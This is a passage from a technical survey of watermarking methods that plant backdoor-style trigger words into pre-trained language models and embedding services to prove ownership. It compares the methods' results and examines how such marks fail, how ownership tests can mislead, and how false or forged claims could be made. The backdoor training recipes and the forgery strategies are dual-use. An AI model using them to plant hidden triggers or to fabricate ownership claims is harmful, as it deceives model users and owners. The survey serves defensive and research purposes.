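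- *POR-1* divides the 768 numbers into eight blocks. The first trigger's target is −1 throughout. Each following target turns one more block to 1, until the ninth is 1 throughout.
- *POR-2* uses three blocks and gives a trigger to each of the eight possible combinations of signs.

Shen's group then measured what share of a task's labels the triggers reached, averaged over ten repetitions. The "if independent" columns apply the formula above:

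| Dataset | Labels | POR-1, nine triggers | If independent | POR-2, eight triggers | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 75% | 92% | 95% | 90% |
| Subjects | 4 | 77.5% | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| YouTube | 9 | 45.6% | 65% | 67.8% | 61% |

POR-1 does clearly worse than independent triggers would. Its neighbouring targets match in seven of their eight blocks, so a random two-label head would give two neighbours the same label about 77% of the time. POR-2 does about as well as independent triggers or slightly better.

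Opposite target vectors don't guarantee that triggers will reach different labels either. Du and colleagues retested POR-1 with three triggers, whose targets should have included one vector of all −1 and one of all 1, but the triggers reached only one of SST-2's two labels.

POR training alters the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, whereas the marks in the previous section sit in the trigger's word embedding. When Shen's group gave a marked BERT model the word embeddings of an unmarked one, it still computed the planned vectors for triggered texts, with a cosine similarity of 1.00 to those from the fully marked model. A model with marked embeddings and unmarked upper layers produced ordinary vectors. In an example sentence, the CLS token's attention weight on part of the trigger "uw" was far higher in the marked model than in an unmarked one.

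This may be why POR does not need rare triggers. When Shen's group used "the" as a trigger, it took fewer than two insertions on average to change a label, although the word occurs some 40,000 times in the customer's 8,000 training texts. A few occurrences of "the" in a normal review did not activate the backdoor. "Great" and "bad" were much less effective on product reviews, requiring 8.4 and 14.8 insertions, presumably because sentiment training changes how a model processes those words.

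The number of trigger copies inserted in each training text during marking also affects how many the owner later needs to change a label. With one to three copies in training, the owner needed 1.2 on average, but with nine, the owner needed about ten. The model trained with nine copies seems to have learned not to respond to a single one.

### PLMmark: vectors that the training finds

In PLMmark, Li and colleagues choose which texts should have similar representations but let training determine the vectors. They derive six trigger tokens from the owner's digital signature and create each triggered text by inserting one of these tokens five times into a text from WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. This gives seven groups of texts, one for each trigger and one for the ordinary texts.

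The embedding loss comes from contrastive learning, a family of methods that trains a model by comparing examples with each other. In the supervised kind, group labels determine which examples belong together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{emd} = \sum_{i} \frac{-1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(v_i \cdot v_p / \tau)}{\sum_{a \in A(i)} \exp(v_i \cdot v_a / \tau)} .$$

For each text $i$ in a batch, $A(i)$ is the set of all other texts in the batch, and $P(i)$ contains those in the same group as $i$. The fraction is large when $v_i$ is more similar to the vectors of its own group than to the rest. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the fraction.

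Suppose text $i$ has one partner and two strangers in a batch, with $\tau = 0.5$. If its dot product with all three is 0.5, the fraction is 1/3 and the text contributes 1.10 to the loss. If training raises the partner's dot product to 0.9 and lowers the strangers' to 0.1, the fraction rises to 0.71 and the contribution falls to 0.34. Over many batches, this moves texts in the same group closer together and different groups further apart.

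The ordinary texts are a group too, so this loss alone would pull film reviews and news stories together and erase the differences that customers pay for. The fidelity loss prevents this. As in POR, it compares the vectors of ordinary texts with those from an unmarked reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{fid} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i \in D} \mathrm{MSE}\left(v_i^{wmk}, v_i^{ref}\right),$$

where $D$ contains the ordinary texts in the batch. Ordinary texts thus stay roughly where they were, and the triggered groups have to move away from them.

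Because the content of a triggered text stops mattering, Li and colleagues expect that a trigger submitted alone will land in the same place as a text containing it. They build their extraction rate, WACC, on this. The owner first queries the service with the bare trigger and notes the label. The owner then inserts the trigger into texts that belong to other classes and counts how many take the noted label. Li's group retrained NeuBA and POR with their own triggers and settings and measured them in the same way. The averages over five runs, in per cent, were:

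| Model and method | SST-2 | SST-5 | Offenseval | Lingspam | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, NeuBA | 66.39 | 75.16 | 82.05 | 69.45 | 28.97 |
| BERT, POR | 77.55 | 84.36 | 96.90 | 46.91 | 32.93 |
| BERT, PLMmark | 99.61 | 99.89 | 99.89 | 98.82 | 91.76 |
| RoBERTa, NeuBA | 62.68 | 68.53 | 92.40 | 40.41 | 44.91 |
| RoBERTa, POR | 38.58 | 76.19 | 70.08 | 55.43 | 26.94 |
| RoBERTa, PLMmark | 95.03 | 86.11 | 99.96 | 70.06 | 68.36 |

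SST-5 sorts film-review sentences into five grades, Offenseval contains abusive posts, and Lingspam contains e-mails. On BERT, PLMmark's rate is close to 100% except on AG News, where it is 91.76%. PLMmark also leads on RoBERTa, but its rate falls to 70.06% on Lingspam and 68.36% on AG News. Li's group do not explain the drop.

The rates depend partly on how many times the trigger appears in each text. An average SST-2 sentence has fewer than ten words, so with five insertions, triggers make up about a third of the tested text. The number of insertions matters little on SST-2, where a single one gave 98.68%. On AG News, one insertion gave 74.08%, two gave 82.68%, and three or more gave about 92%.

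PLMmark slightly reduces accuracy. Its classifiers scored below both NeuBA's and POR's in nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset. The largest loss compared with an unmarked model was 1.8 percentage points, for RoBERTa on SST-5. A customer would hardly notice this, but the consistency suggests that the loss is not due to chance.

### Why fixed vectors did worse

Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the random values from which customers' heads start. In their view, hand-chosen vectors use only part of a space with hundreds of dimensions, and whether they work depends heavily on those starting values. This would also explain why NeuBA's and POR's rates fluctuate more. Contrastive training spreads the groups according to the model, so unfavorable starting values are less likely to spoil the result.

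This explanation seems incomplete. If every triggered text had the same vector after fine-tuning, any head would give them all one label. The head's starting values would decide which label, but the share of matching labels would be 100%. For the rate to fall, the vectors of the triggered texts must spread out during fine-tuning, or the vector of the bare trigger must differ from theirs. The head's starting values then determine whether the boundary runs through the scattered texts, as with head B above.

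The 2023 study by Gu and colleagues offers some evidence of such spreading. They plotted SST-2 sentences with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional vectors to two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours close. After NeuBA's training, triggered and ordinary sentences formed separate clusters, but fine-tuning on SST-2 mixed them again. With Gu and colleagues' own contrastive mark, the triggered sentences stayed separate after fine-tuning. t-SNE plots can exaggerate or hide distances, and these cover only one model and one dataset, but the mixing is the kind of change that would produce mixed labels.

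Li's group also plotted their vectors in two dimensions. The ordinary texts and the six groups of triggered texts form seven clusters, and each bare trigger falls inside the cluster of texts that contain it, although the loss does not require this. The plot shows the marked pre-trained model before any customer has fine-tuned it, so it supports the reasoning behind WACC but cannot show that the clusters survive fine-tuning.

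Du and colleagues, who include four of PLMmark's six authors, found that the representation of a trigger alone is sometimes in a different region from those of texts that contain it. Suppose a classifier labels "cf" alone "positive" but labels every review containing it "negative". The mark then works perfectly, yet WACC is close to zero. Du's group therefore inserts the trigger into a batch of validation texts and takes the most frequent label as the planned one.

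With this definition and different training settings, POR looks much stronger. Averaged over its triggers, POR-1 reached 95.28% on AG News and POR-2 98.45%, whereas Li's group measured 32.93% for POR. UOR, which uses nearly the same contrastive loss as PLMmark, reached 99.96%. Its advantage was that it covered more labels. Six UOR triggers reached all four AG News labels, while POR-1 reached two and POR-2 three.

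NeuBA did not recover in the same way. On SST-2, Du's group measured an average of 11.92%, barely above the 9.58% for an unmarked model, whereas Li's group had measured 66.39%. In Shen and colleagues' tests, NeuBA's triggers succeeded 31% to 36% of the time with one insertion, compared with 78.3% for POR. One NeuBA trigger, "≡", succeeded 98.7% of the time in the version its developers published, but "⊕" succeeded only 6.5% of the time. Contrastive marks thus consistently outperform NeuBA, though the margin varies enormously. Their lead over POR may be due in large part to how Li's group trained and measured POR.

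Even with contrastive training, the labels that triggers reach depend partly on chance. When Du's group classified Twitter posts as abusive or acceptable, all three UOR triggers reached the same label. Searching the vocabulary for better trigger words solved this problem. On Yahoo questions sorted into ten topics, the search raised UOR's score from 43.48% to 75.80%. This score averages the best success rate for each label and counts an unreached label as zero. No arrangement of vectors could cover every label of every task, because fine-tuning changes the space in ways that depend on the customer.

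### Similarity, dissimilarity and disturbed weights

Gu's 2023 method needs only one trigger, for instance "cf". Where PLMmark uses a single loss over seven groups, Gu's group use two separate terms. Let $x_i$ be a text, $x_i^*$ the same text with the trigger, $E$ the model's representation and sim the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{sim} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{sim}\left(E(x_i^*), E(x_j^*)\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{dis} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\mathrm{sim}(E(x_i), E(x_j^*))} .$$

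The similarity term falls as triggered texts become more alike. The dissimilarity term falls as they move away from ordinary texts. Gu and colleagues add the second term to protect the mark. A customer fine-tunes on ordinary texts, and the changes should have less effect on vectors that lie far from them. The complete objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{PLM} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{sim} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{dis},$$

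with both $\lambda$ set to 1. Here the ordinary pre-training loss $\mathcal{L}_{PLM}$ preserves the model's usefulness, so there is no need for a frozen reference copy. Unlike PLMmark's loss, nothing in this objective pulls ordinary texts together. The marking is also cheap. The contrastive part of the loss levelled off within about a hundred training steps of 64 texts each.

To make the mark harder to remove, Gu's group disturb the model's weights while they train it. They treat fine-tuning and pruning alike as unknown changes to the weights $\theta$ and want the loss to stay low for any change up to a certain size $\gamma$. At each step they look for a small change $\delta$ that damages the model's training objective, then compute the update at the damaged weights:

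$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\gamma\left(\delta + \eta_2 \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert} \lVert \theta \rVert\right), \qquad \theta \leftarrow (\theta + \delta) - \eta_3 \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta + \delta).$$

In the left-hand formula, $g$ is the gradient of the loss at $\theta + \delta$, so $\delta$ moves in the direction that raises the loss fastest. $\Pi_\gamma$ shrinks $\delta$ if it exceeds the permitted size, and $\eta_2$ and $\eta_3$ are the two step sizes. Training should end in a flat region, where a small change to the weights in any direction hardly weakens the mark.

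Gu's group report the confidence of a statistical test that compares the labels of a hundred texts with and without the trigger. This differs from an extraction rate because the confidence that labels have shifted can be close to 100% even when some triggered texts keep theirs. For both sizes of BERT and RoBERTa, the confidence was at least 99.87% on IMDB, SST-2 and AG News. For NeuBA, it was zero on SST-2 and IMDB, the same as for an unmarked model to within rounding.

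Disturbing the weights barely changed these results, since there was little left to improve. The exception was ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, whose confidence on SST-2 rose from 93.46% to 100%. Disturbing the weights is supposed to help most when somebody prunes the model.

### SSL-WM: one method for text and images

A similar idea works for image encoders. Lv, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SSL-WM*, add a single term to whatever loss the encoder already uses:

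$$\mathcal{L}_{wm} = -\sum_{i \neq j} s\left(e(x_i \oplus wm),\ e(x_j \oplus wm)\right),$$

where $e$ is the encoder, $wm$ the mark that they add to an input and $s$ a measure of similarity. No term pushes marked inputs away from ordinary ones. An encoder could satisfy this loss by giving every input the same vector, but it would then be useless, and its ordinary training loss prevents that. In Lv's plots for image encoders, the marked inputs mostly formed a cluster of their own anyway.

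Lv and colleagues insert their text trigger, "bbb", into a mixture of Wikipedia articles, film reviews and two collections of sentence pairs, in case a mark learned on one kind of data does not work on another. Marking BERT took 46 minutes on a machine with two graphics cards.

To check a suspect service, the owner measures the entropy of its labels, that is, how evenly they are spread over the classes. A balanced batch with two labels has an entropy of 1 bit, and a batch with only one label has an entropy of 0. The owner measures several ordinary batches and one marked batch and computes

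$$\text{outlier index} = \frac{\mathrm{median}(H) - H_{wm}}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}},$$

where $H_{wm}$ is the marked batch's entropy and MAD is the median distance of all the entropies $H$ from their median. An index above 3 counts as a sign of the mark. The owner does not need to know which label the trigger produces or what the bare trigger does.

After fine-tuning, the marked BERT models scored 16.18 on SNLI, 63.42 on MRPC (a collection of possible paraphrases) and 55.27 on IMDB. Unmarked models scored no more than 1.22. The mark lowered accuracy most on SNLI, by 1.5 percentage points.

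The index can be high even when the trigger changes only some of the labels. Balanced batches from a good classifier all have nearly the same entropy, so the MAD is very small. If the MAD is 0.002 and the trigger shifts a two-label batch from an even split to 70 and 30 per cent, the entropy falls to 0.88 and the index is about 40.

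## When changed labels count as evidence of ownership

Suppose the firm adds "cf" to a batch of reviews and the sentiment service's labels change. To build a case on this, the firm has to establish three claims:

- *Reaction*: the trigger changes the labels that the service returns.
- *Planting*: somebody trained the model to react this way, so the change is more than an unmarked model's confusion over a strange word.
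- *Authorship*: the firm did that training.

A test on labels measures how strongly a model reacts to the trigger. A strong reaction is evidence that someone planted the trigger only if unmarked models rarely react as strongly. It is not evidence of who planted it unless something ties the trigger to the firm.

Even if the firm establishes all three, it has not shown that the company lacks a licence, because if every customer gets the same marked model, a licensed customer's service will react to "cf" too. Masrani and colleagues therefore train a separate key into each client's copy, which would also help the owner find out whose copy leaked.

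### A label chosen in advance

In the 2022 method of Gu and colleagues, the owner claims the model if the extraction rate for the target label exceeds a fixed threshold. Gu's group does not give a value for the threshold or report extraction rates for unmarked models, so it is hard to tell how unusual a rate of 72%, one of their lower results, would be for a service that does not use the owner's model.

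Testing more reviews does not solve this, because mistakes on reviews that contain the same trigger are not independent. Suppose an unmarked classifier wrongly labels 8% of negative reviews "positive". If its mistakes were independent, the chance of more than 50 mistakes in 100 negative reviews would be practically zero. But a classifier that happens to treat "cf" as praise will do so in all 100 reviews if each contains that trigger. The firm learns precisely how one model reacts to one word, but very little about how often unmarked models react that way.

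For changed labels to count as evidence of ownership, the firm needs either other unmarked models for comparison or several triggers whose labels it recorded beforehand. Suppose an unmarked two-label model reacts strongly to all six of the firm's triggers, and each trigger is equally likely to produce either label. The chance that all six labels match the firm's record is 1 in 64.

Masrani and colleagues report a false-positive rate for this method. They marked a model using one dataset of sentence pairs, fine-tuned it for various tasks and inserted a different random key into each test text. The share of texts given the target label ranged from 0.4% on AG News to 13.8% on MNLI. This is a useful check on ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often innocent models pass the test, because the tested model carries the mark. The rate is also an average over thousands of different keys,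 so a single wrong key that worked on every text would hardly affect it.

### The label that the trigger gets alone

PLMmark instead compares the label of each triggered text with the label the trigger gets on its own. In Li and colleagues' scheme, a trusted authority runs this test after checking the claimant's digital signature and deriving the triggers from it. The authority combines the results for all the triggers into one extraction rate, WACC, excluding texts whose true label already matches the label of the trigger alone.

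Masrani and colleagues describe PLMmark's rate as the fraction of labels that flip when the text contains the trigger, but PLMmark counts only flips to the label that the trigger receives on its own. The two counts can differ widely. Suppose a news service sorts stories into four topics and labels the trigger alone "sport". The authority inserts the trigger into 100 correctly labelled stories on other topics. Of these, 55 become "sport", 35 move to another wrong topic and 10 keep their label. Counting every flip would give 90%, but PLMmark's rate is 55%.

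PLMmark's count is better evidence that the trigger was planted. A word that only confuses a classifier may scatter texts over several labels, whereas PLMmark's training is meant to gather them under one. With only two labels, the two counts are nearly the same, because a changed label can only become the other one. They still differ on texts that the service had already misclassified, because PLMmark compares the new label with the true one and can count such a text as a match even if the trigger didn't change its label.

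This is one reason why unmarked models score above zero. Li's group measured the rate for marked and unmarked models, using either the signature from which they had derived the embedded triggers or a different one. The rates and the resulting thresholds, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | Marked model, owner's signature | Marked model, other signature | Unmarked model, owner's signature | Unmarked model, other signature | Threshold |
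|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 99.61 | 18.29 | 10.21 | 11.93 | 60.21 |
| SST-5 | 99.89 | 27.38 | 17.38 | 20.03 | 67.38 |
| Offenseval | 99.89 | 43.49 | 40.39 | 42.57 | 90.39 |
| Lingspam | 98.82 | 3.07 | 0.99 | 1.35 | 50.99 |
| AG News | 91.76 | 5.07 | 4.68 | 3.27 | 54.68 |

Unmarked models give the planned label most often on Offenseval, where 40.39% of the tested posts receive it. Li and colleagues suspect that random tokens fit badly into such posts and so cause mistakes. The choice of texts may also contribute. A random token contains no abuse, so an ordinary classifier probably labels it acceptable. In that case, the authority tests only abusive posts and counts how many the classifier labels acceptable. This share can be much higher than the classifier's overall error rate, which was about 15%. Adding five random tokens to a post of about 22 words may also make the abuse harder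 to recognise.

The explanation is simpler for SST-5, where the unmarked classifier gets the grade wrong for 47% of sentences even without a trigger, and some of those wrong grades match the planned label.

Because of these differences, Li's group set a separate threshold for each task, 50 percentage points above the unmarked model's rate. This is more careful than using one threshold for every task, but they do not derive the 50 points from an acceptable rate of false accusations. On Offenseval, the marked model exceeds the threshold by less than ten points, so a copy that had lost a little of its mark would fall below it. If the unmarked rate for some task were above 50%, the threshold would exceed 100% and no model could pass.

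The baseline should also reflect how much unmarked models differ from each other, because an innocent competitor's model may have a rate well above average. Li and colleagues give a single rate for each dataset, without the spread. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, a 2023 paper by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, discusses three ways to set the threshold for judging a model stolen: the highest rate among independently trained models, the lowest rate among known copies, or the average over both kinds. The highest independent rate lets few thieves escape but may also flag an innocent model. Using the lowest rate among copies makes false accusations harder, but a thief then needs to weaken the mark only slightly to escape.

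### Comparing label counts

The 2023 method of Gu and colleagues requires neither a planned label nor texts with known labels. The owner submits a batch of texts, submits the same texts again with the trigger, and compares the label counts using a chi-square test. The statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{g}\sum_{k} \frac{(O_{gk} - E_{gk})^2}{E_{gk}},$$

where $O_{gk}$ is how often label $k$ occurs in batch $g$. $E_{gk}$ is the expected count if the trigger makes no difference, which for two batches of equal size is the average of their counts.

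Suppose the service labels 100 reviews as 50 positive and 50 negative. With the trigger, it labels 95 positive and 5 negative. The expected counts are 72.5 and 27.5, and each observed count is 22.5 away from its expected value:

$$\chi^2 = 2 \times \frac{22.5^2}{72.5} + 2 \times \frac{22.5^2}{27.5} \approx 14.0 + 36.8 = 50.8 .$$

If the trigger had no effect and the batches were independent, a value this large would occur about once in a trillion tests. Gu's group report one minus this probability as the confidence level, which here is effectively 100%.

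If an unmarked model's counts shift from 50 and 50 to 62 and 38, the expected counts are 56 and 44, and the statistic is about 2.9. Chance alone would produce a value at least this large in about 9% of tests, so the model gets a "confidence" of 91%.

A figure of 91% means that chance alone would produce so large a shift only about 9% of the time. Gu and colleagues mistakenly propose treating such a figure as the probability that the suspect model contains a watermark, which also depends on how common copies are. Suppose the firm tests 100 services, two of which run copies. About nine of the 98 innocent services will reach 91% by chance, and both copies will probably reach it too. If the firm accused every service at or above 91%, it would be right in about two cases out of eleven.

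The figure also depends on the number of queries. If the firm tests the same unmarked model on 1,000 reviews and the counts shift from 500 and 500 to 620 and 380, the statistic is ten times larger and the confidence exceeds 99.9999%. The firm has only measured the model's slight reaction to the trigger more precisely. The test checks whether the trigger has any effect, and a strange word may well have some effect on an unmarked model.

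An extraction rate is easier to interpret here. Suppose the trigger changes labels only from negative to positive, and the bare trigger is also labeled "positive". The trigger changes the labels of 45 of 50 negative reviews (90%) in the marked model and 12 of 50 (24%) in the unmarked one, which is far below PLMmark's SST-2 threshold of about 60%. The unmarked model's rate would still be 24% with 1,000 reviews.

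Another problem is that the chi-square test assumes two independent batches, but here the same texts are used twice, and an unmarked model should give them almost the same labels both times. The usual test for paired data with two labels is McNemar's, which compares how many texts changed label in each direction. If 12 reviews changed from negative to positive and none changed back, McNemar's test gives a confidence of about 99.95%, while the chi-square test gives 91% on the same labels.

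The mix of texts also affects the statistic. Suppose a spam filter labels 95 of 100 e-mails legitimate, and the trigger makes it label all 100 legitimate. Although the mark works perfectly, the statistic is only about 5.1 and the confidence is 97.6%. If a trigger reversed every label in an evenly split batch, the counts would stay the same and the statistic would be zero. An owner should therefore start with a balanced batch and check the labels of individual texts as well as the totals.

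### Unmarked models that react

Gu's group expected rare, meaningless triggers to leave an unmarked model's labels almost unchanged. This held for film reviews, but on AG News the average confidence was much higher:

| Unmarked model | Average confidence on AG News (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 32.29 | 23.13 |
| BERT-large | 40.13 | 25.89 |
| RoBERTa-base | 42.13 | 22.10 |
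| RoBERTa-large | 45.25 | 23.22 |
| ALBERT | 53.55 | 4.30 |

An average confidence of about 50% would be normal for two independent batches even if the trigger had no effect, because the confidence would then be spread roughly evenly between 0% and 100%. It is surprising when the same 100 texts are used twice, because if each of the four topics starts with 25 stories, a net seven stories must move from one topic to another to give a confidence of 43%. The trigger seems to have affected the unmarked news classifiers, although Gu and colleagues do not discuss this.

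The marked models still stand out, because all of them reached at least 99.97% on AG News. But Gu's group propose no cut-off, and the usual cut-off of 95% may be too low. A model one standard deviation above the BERT-large average would reach 66%. An owner who wants to accuse a news service should first run the same texts and trigger through several unmarked news classifiers, as Li's group did with theirs.

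### Triggers derived from a signature

None of this shows who planted the reaction, and a widely used trigger like "cf" isn't tied to one owner. PLMmark instead derives its triggers from the owner's digital signature. Only someone with the owner's secret private key can create this signature, but anyone can check it with the owner's public key.

The owner writes an identity message that links them to the model and signs it using RSA, a standard signature method. A hash function called SHA-256 then turns the signature into a number with up to 256 binary digits. The same input always gives the same number, but there is no known practical way to find an input that gives a number chosen beforehand. The owner divides this number by the size of the model's vocabulary, and the remainder is the index of the first trigger. Hashing the number again gives the next trigger, and so on:

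$$h_1 = H(\mathrm{sig}), \qquad h_i = H(h_{i-1}), \qquad \mathrm{index}_i = h_i \bmod V,$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

Suppose the first hash were 1,000,007 and the vocabulary had 30,000 tokens. The remainder would be 10,007, so the first trigger would be token number 10,007. Real hashes are far larger, but the calculation is the same. The triggers can be ordinary tokens, such as "c", "lined" and "intro" in Li and colleagues' illustration.

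A forger might find six words that all push a competitor's model towards one label. To present them as triggers, the forger would need a signature that produces exactly these words in this order. Many hashes leave the right remainder for any one word, but each hash after the first must also be the hash of the previous one, and the first must come from a valid signature on the forger's own message. Li's group argue that nobody can build such a chain backwards. Trying signatures at random would take about $30{,}000^6$, or $7 \times 10^{26}$, attempts.

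### Searching forwards for a signature

That number applies to six particular words, but a forger can use any six that pass the test. The forger could first list all the words that naturally push the target model towards the label each word gets on its own. The forger then adds a serial number to the identity message, signs it, computes the six triggers and checks whether all six are on the list. If not, the forger changes the serial number and tries again.

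If a share $q$ of the vocabulary works as triggers, a random signature gives six working triggers with probability $q^6$. That is one in a trillion if $q$ is 1% and one in 64 million if $q$ is 5%. An ordinary computer could probably try 64 million signatures in a day, so the scheme's security depends on how rare natural triggers are as well as on SHA-256. Since the authority combines the results for all six triggers, a claim may succeed even if one trigger is weak.

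Li and colleagues did not test this kind of search. Their forged signatures were wrong signatures that nobody had selected for their effect on the model. The low rates for these signatures on SST-2 suggest that strong natural triggers are uncommon there, but we cannot tell from an average how uncommon they are.

The claimant must not be free to choose the test conditions either. PLMmark's procedure takes the number of triggers as an input, and the claimant submits the rule for inserting them. If 1% of words worked as triggers, a forger who could use one trigger instead of six would need only about 100 signatures. More insertions per text would probably make more words work. An authority can prevent both by setting the number of triggers and insertions for everyone. It could also give each owner a random number to include in the message before marking, so that nobody can keep changing the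 message until the triggers suit them.

### Two marks in one model

Instead of forging, the unlicensed company can take the easier route of signing its own message and training the resulting triggers into its copy of the firm's model. If both marks survive, the service reacts to both claimants' triggers, and both signatures are genuine. Li and colleagues' verification procedure does not include a date, so it cannot show who marked the model first.

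Liu and colleagues propose that each owner register a timestamped commitment, similar to Adi and colleagues', covering the owner's identity, the model and the triggers. If both claims pass the test, the judge accepts the earlier one. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule for fingerprints, which identify a model by features it already has and so don't require changing it.

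The rule works only if the real owner registers first. An owner that releases its model in January and registers it in June may find that another company registered a marked copy in March. The authority can then compare the two submitted models. The copy should contain both marks, while the original contains only the owner's.

*iSeal* (2025), a fingerprinting scheme for large language models, relies on this asymmetry. A later developer can add a fingerprint to its own variant but not to the base model that the original developer holds, so it can claim only the variant. The firm therefore needs to keep an unaltered copy of the model it released. The comparison becomes less clear if the company removes the firm's mark from the model it submits.

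### Claims registered before the model exists

Timestamps stop people from searching for triggers in a model that its owner has already registered, but they do not stop a claimant from registering triggers that will work on models nobody has built yet. Liu and colleagues call this a false claim and distinguish it from forgery, which requires the target model.

Their attack uses adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to cause a model to make a mistake. They often fool other models trained for the same task. To attack the scheme of Adi and colleagues, the false claimant alters ordinary photographs until the claimant's own model mislabels them, then registers them as a trigger set, without training a mark into any model. Liu's group optimised the photographs on several independently trained models at once so that they would fool more models.

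They then tested whether innocent models would match enough of the wrong labels to pass. The figures for Adi and colleagues' scheme, with 100 trigger images per test, were:

| Innocent model | Wrong labels matched (%) | Threshold: average of independent models and copies (%) | Threshold: lowest rate among copies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 94.3 | 29.0 | 48.0 |
| ImageNet classifier with ten classes | 72.6 | 23.5 | 32.0 |
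| Amazon Rekognition | 68.4 | 42.4 | 59.0 |

In each of these cases, the claimant's model had a different structure from the innocent one, and in the first two it was also trained on different images. Amazon Rekognition is a commercial image-analysis service, and Liu's group knew neither its structure nor its training data. With the averaged threshold, false claims succeeded against all six ownership schemes the group tested. Producing the trigger images took less than 20 minutes, not counting the time to train the helper models.

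A false claimant whose model had 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 could claim ownership of an innocent model with 86.3%. The claimant therefore need not be a serious competitor, although Liu and colleagues assume that the claimant has training data similar to the victim's.

These experiments cover only images, whose pixels a claimant can adjust slightly. The equivalent for text would be words that push most classifiers for a task towards the same label. Such words seem easy to find if owners may choose their triggers freely. A claimant could register "unwatchable" with the label "negative", and many sentiment services not built on the claimant's model would return that label. A judge would reject such an obvious word, but might not notice an odd fragment with a similar effect. PLMmark makes this harder because the claimant cannot choose the words directly. But a claimant could search for a suitable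 signature using several classifiers they trained themselves, and register it before the victim's model exists.

Comparing suspect models with a result fixed in advance makes false claims harder. Shao and colleagues attack fingerprints that compare two models' outputs. They adjust images until almost any competent model classifies them correctly with high confidence, so that independent models give nearly the same outputs. For one fingerprint on pictures of dogs, this reduced the average distance between independent models from 0.131 to 0.093. Actual copies averaged 0.108, so the test could mistake the independent models for copies. As a remedy, they have the owner adjust the test inputs until the owner's model produces a chosen signature, and compare suspect models with that signature.

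By this standard, the 2022 test of Gu and colleagues has an advantage because the owner names the target label beforehand. PLMmark accepts whichever label the bare trigger gets, and the chi-square test accepts a shift in any direction. This makes both usable for unknown tasks, but it also lets more accidental reactions count in the claimant's favour.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *SWAP*, argue that labels are a poor place for a mark because so few results are possible. They work with CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, and mark the small sets of learned vectors that adapt it to a task. Images that they altered to fool the ordinary CLIP model also fooled two independently adapted versions. Their own mark does not change the predicted label. They add several classes to the list that CLIP compares with an image, and train the model to rank these classes in a secret order.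 Six classes have 720 possible orders, compared with two possible labels for a film review. But the owner must be able to add classes and see their probabilities, which is impossible with a service that returns only "positive" or "negative".

### What the authority has to do

A judge who only checks signatures and dates will not catch these claims. Liu and colleagues propose that the judge train several independent models, run the claimant's triggers on them, and reject the claim if these models would also count as stolen.

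PLMmark's threshold could have the same effect if the authority measures the unmarked rate with the claimant's own triggers each time. Suppose somebody registers six words that work on 60% of texts in any sentiment classifier. The threshold would rise to 110%, so the claim could not succeed. A threshold calculated once per task, with somebody else's triggers, would not give this protection.

This creates a lot of work for the authority. For PLMmark, it has to check the signature, find labelled texts that match the service's task, and train unmarked classifiers for comparison. It also has to keep the triggers secret, like the judge in Adi and colleagues' scheme. Liu's group warn that a claimant might submit many disputes to learn how the judge's models behave, then design triggers that fail on those models but work on the victim's. They suggest limiting the number of disputes or charging for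 them.

If the judge issued the triggers instead, a claimant could not select words that work on every model, but every owner would have to contact the judge for each model they deploy, even if no dispute arises. Developers could also try to make their models less sensitive to adversarial examples. When Liu and colleagues did this for a CIFAR-10 classifier, the share of false triggers that worked fell from 94.3% to 32.5%, still slightly above the averaged threshold for Adi and colleagues' scheme. Accuracy fell from 86.3% to 83.1%, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long.

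All of this requires an institution that registers models and hears disputes. Shao and colleagues note that there are still no mature legal provisions for such a verifier, and in 2023 Liu's group knew of no model with a timestamped registration. If the victim's model is unregistered, a false claimant can query it first and tailor triggers to it alone. The judge would not find those triggers suspicious, because they need not work on the judge's comparison models.

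## Marks in the vectors an embedding service returns

A firm can instead keep its model private and sell embeddings. A customer submits a text and receives a vector to use for search, recommendations or as input to its own classifier. OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the victim model in most studies of this case, returns 1,536 numbers for each text. An imitator can buy embeddings for many thousands of texts, train a smaller model to reproduce them and open a cheaper service.

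The imitator never receives the firm's weights, so a mark can reach the copy only through the embeddings the imitator buys. The firm can't tell an imitator from any other customer, so it marks everyone's embeddings, and the mark must leave them useful. When the firm checks a competing embedding service for the mark, it learns more from each query than it would from a classifier, because the service returns a whole vector instead of a single label.

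### EmbMarker: mixing in a secret vector

*Are You Copying My Model?* (Peng, Yi and colleagues, 2023) introduced EmbMarker, the first mark for the vectors an embedding service returns. It uses trigger words and one secret target vector.

Rare triggers such as "cf" tend to survive fine-tuning, but they would be useless here because the copy can't learn a trigger's effect if the trigger never occurs in the imitator's texts. Very common triggers would distort many embeddings and make the mark easy to notice. Peng's group therefore counted words in a large collection of Wikipedia articles and randomly chose 20 with a frequency between 0.5% and 1%. For comparison, they also tried NeuBA's design with one rare trigger, and none of the four resulting copies passed the ownership test.

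The more triggers a text contains, the more of the target goes into its embedding. If $S$ is the set of different words in the text and $T$ the set of triggers, the weight of the target is

$$Q(S) = \frac{\min(|S \cap T|, m)}{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of triggers at which the target takes over completely. Peng's group set $m$ to 4. The service then mixes the original embedding $e_o$ with the target $e_t$ and scales the result to length 1:

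$$e_p = \frac{(1-Q)\,e_o + Q\,e_t}{\lVert (1-Q)\,e_o + Q\,e_t \rVert}.$$

Take an embedding of two numbers, $e_o = (1, 0)$, and the target $e_t = (0, 1)$. With one trigger, $Q$ is 1/4 and the mixture is $(0.75, 0.25)$. Its length is 0.79, so the customer receives $(0.95, 0.32)$:

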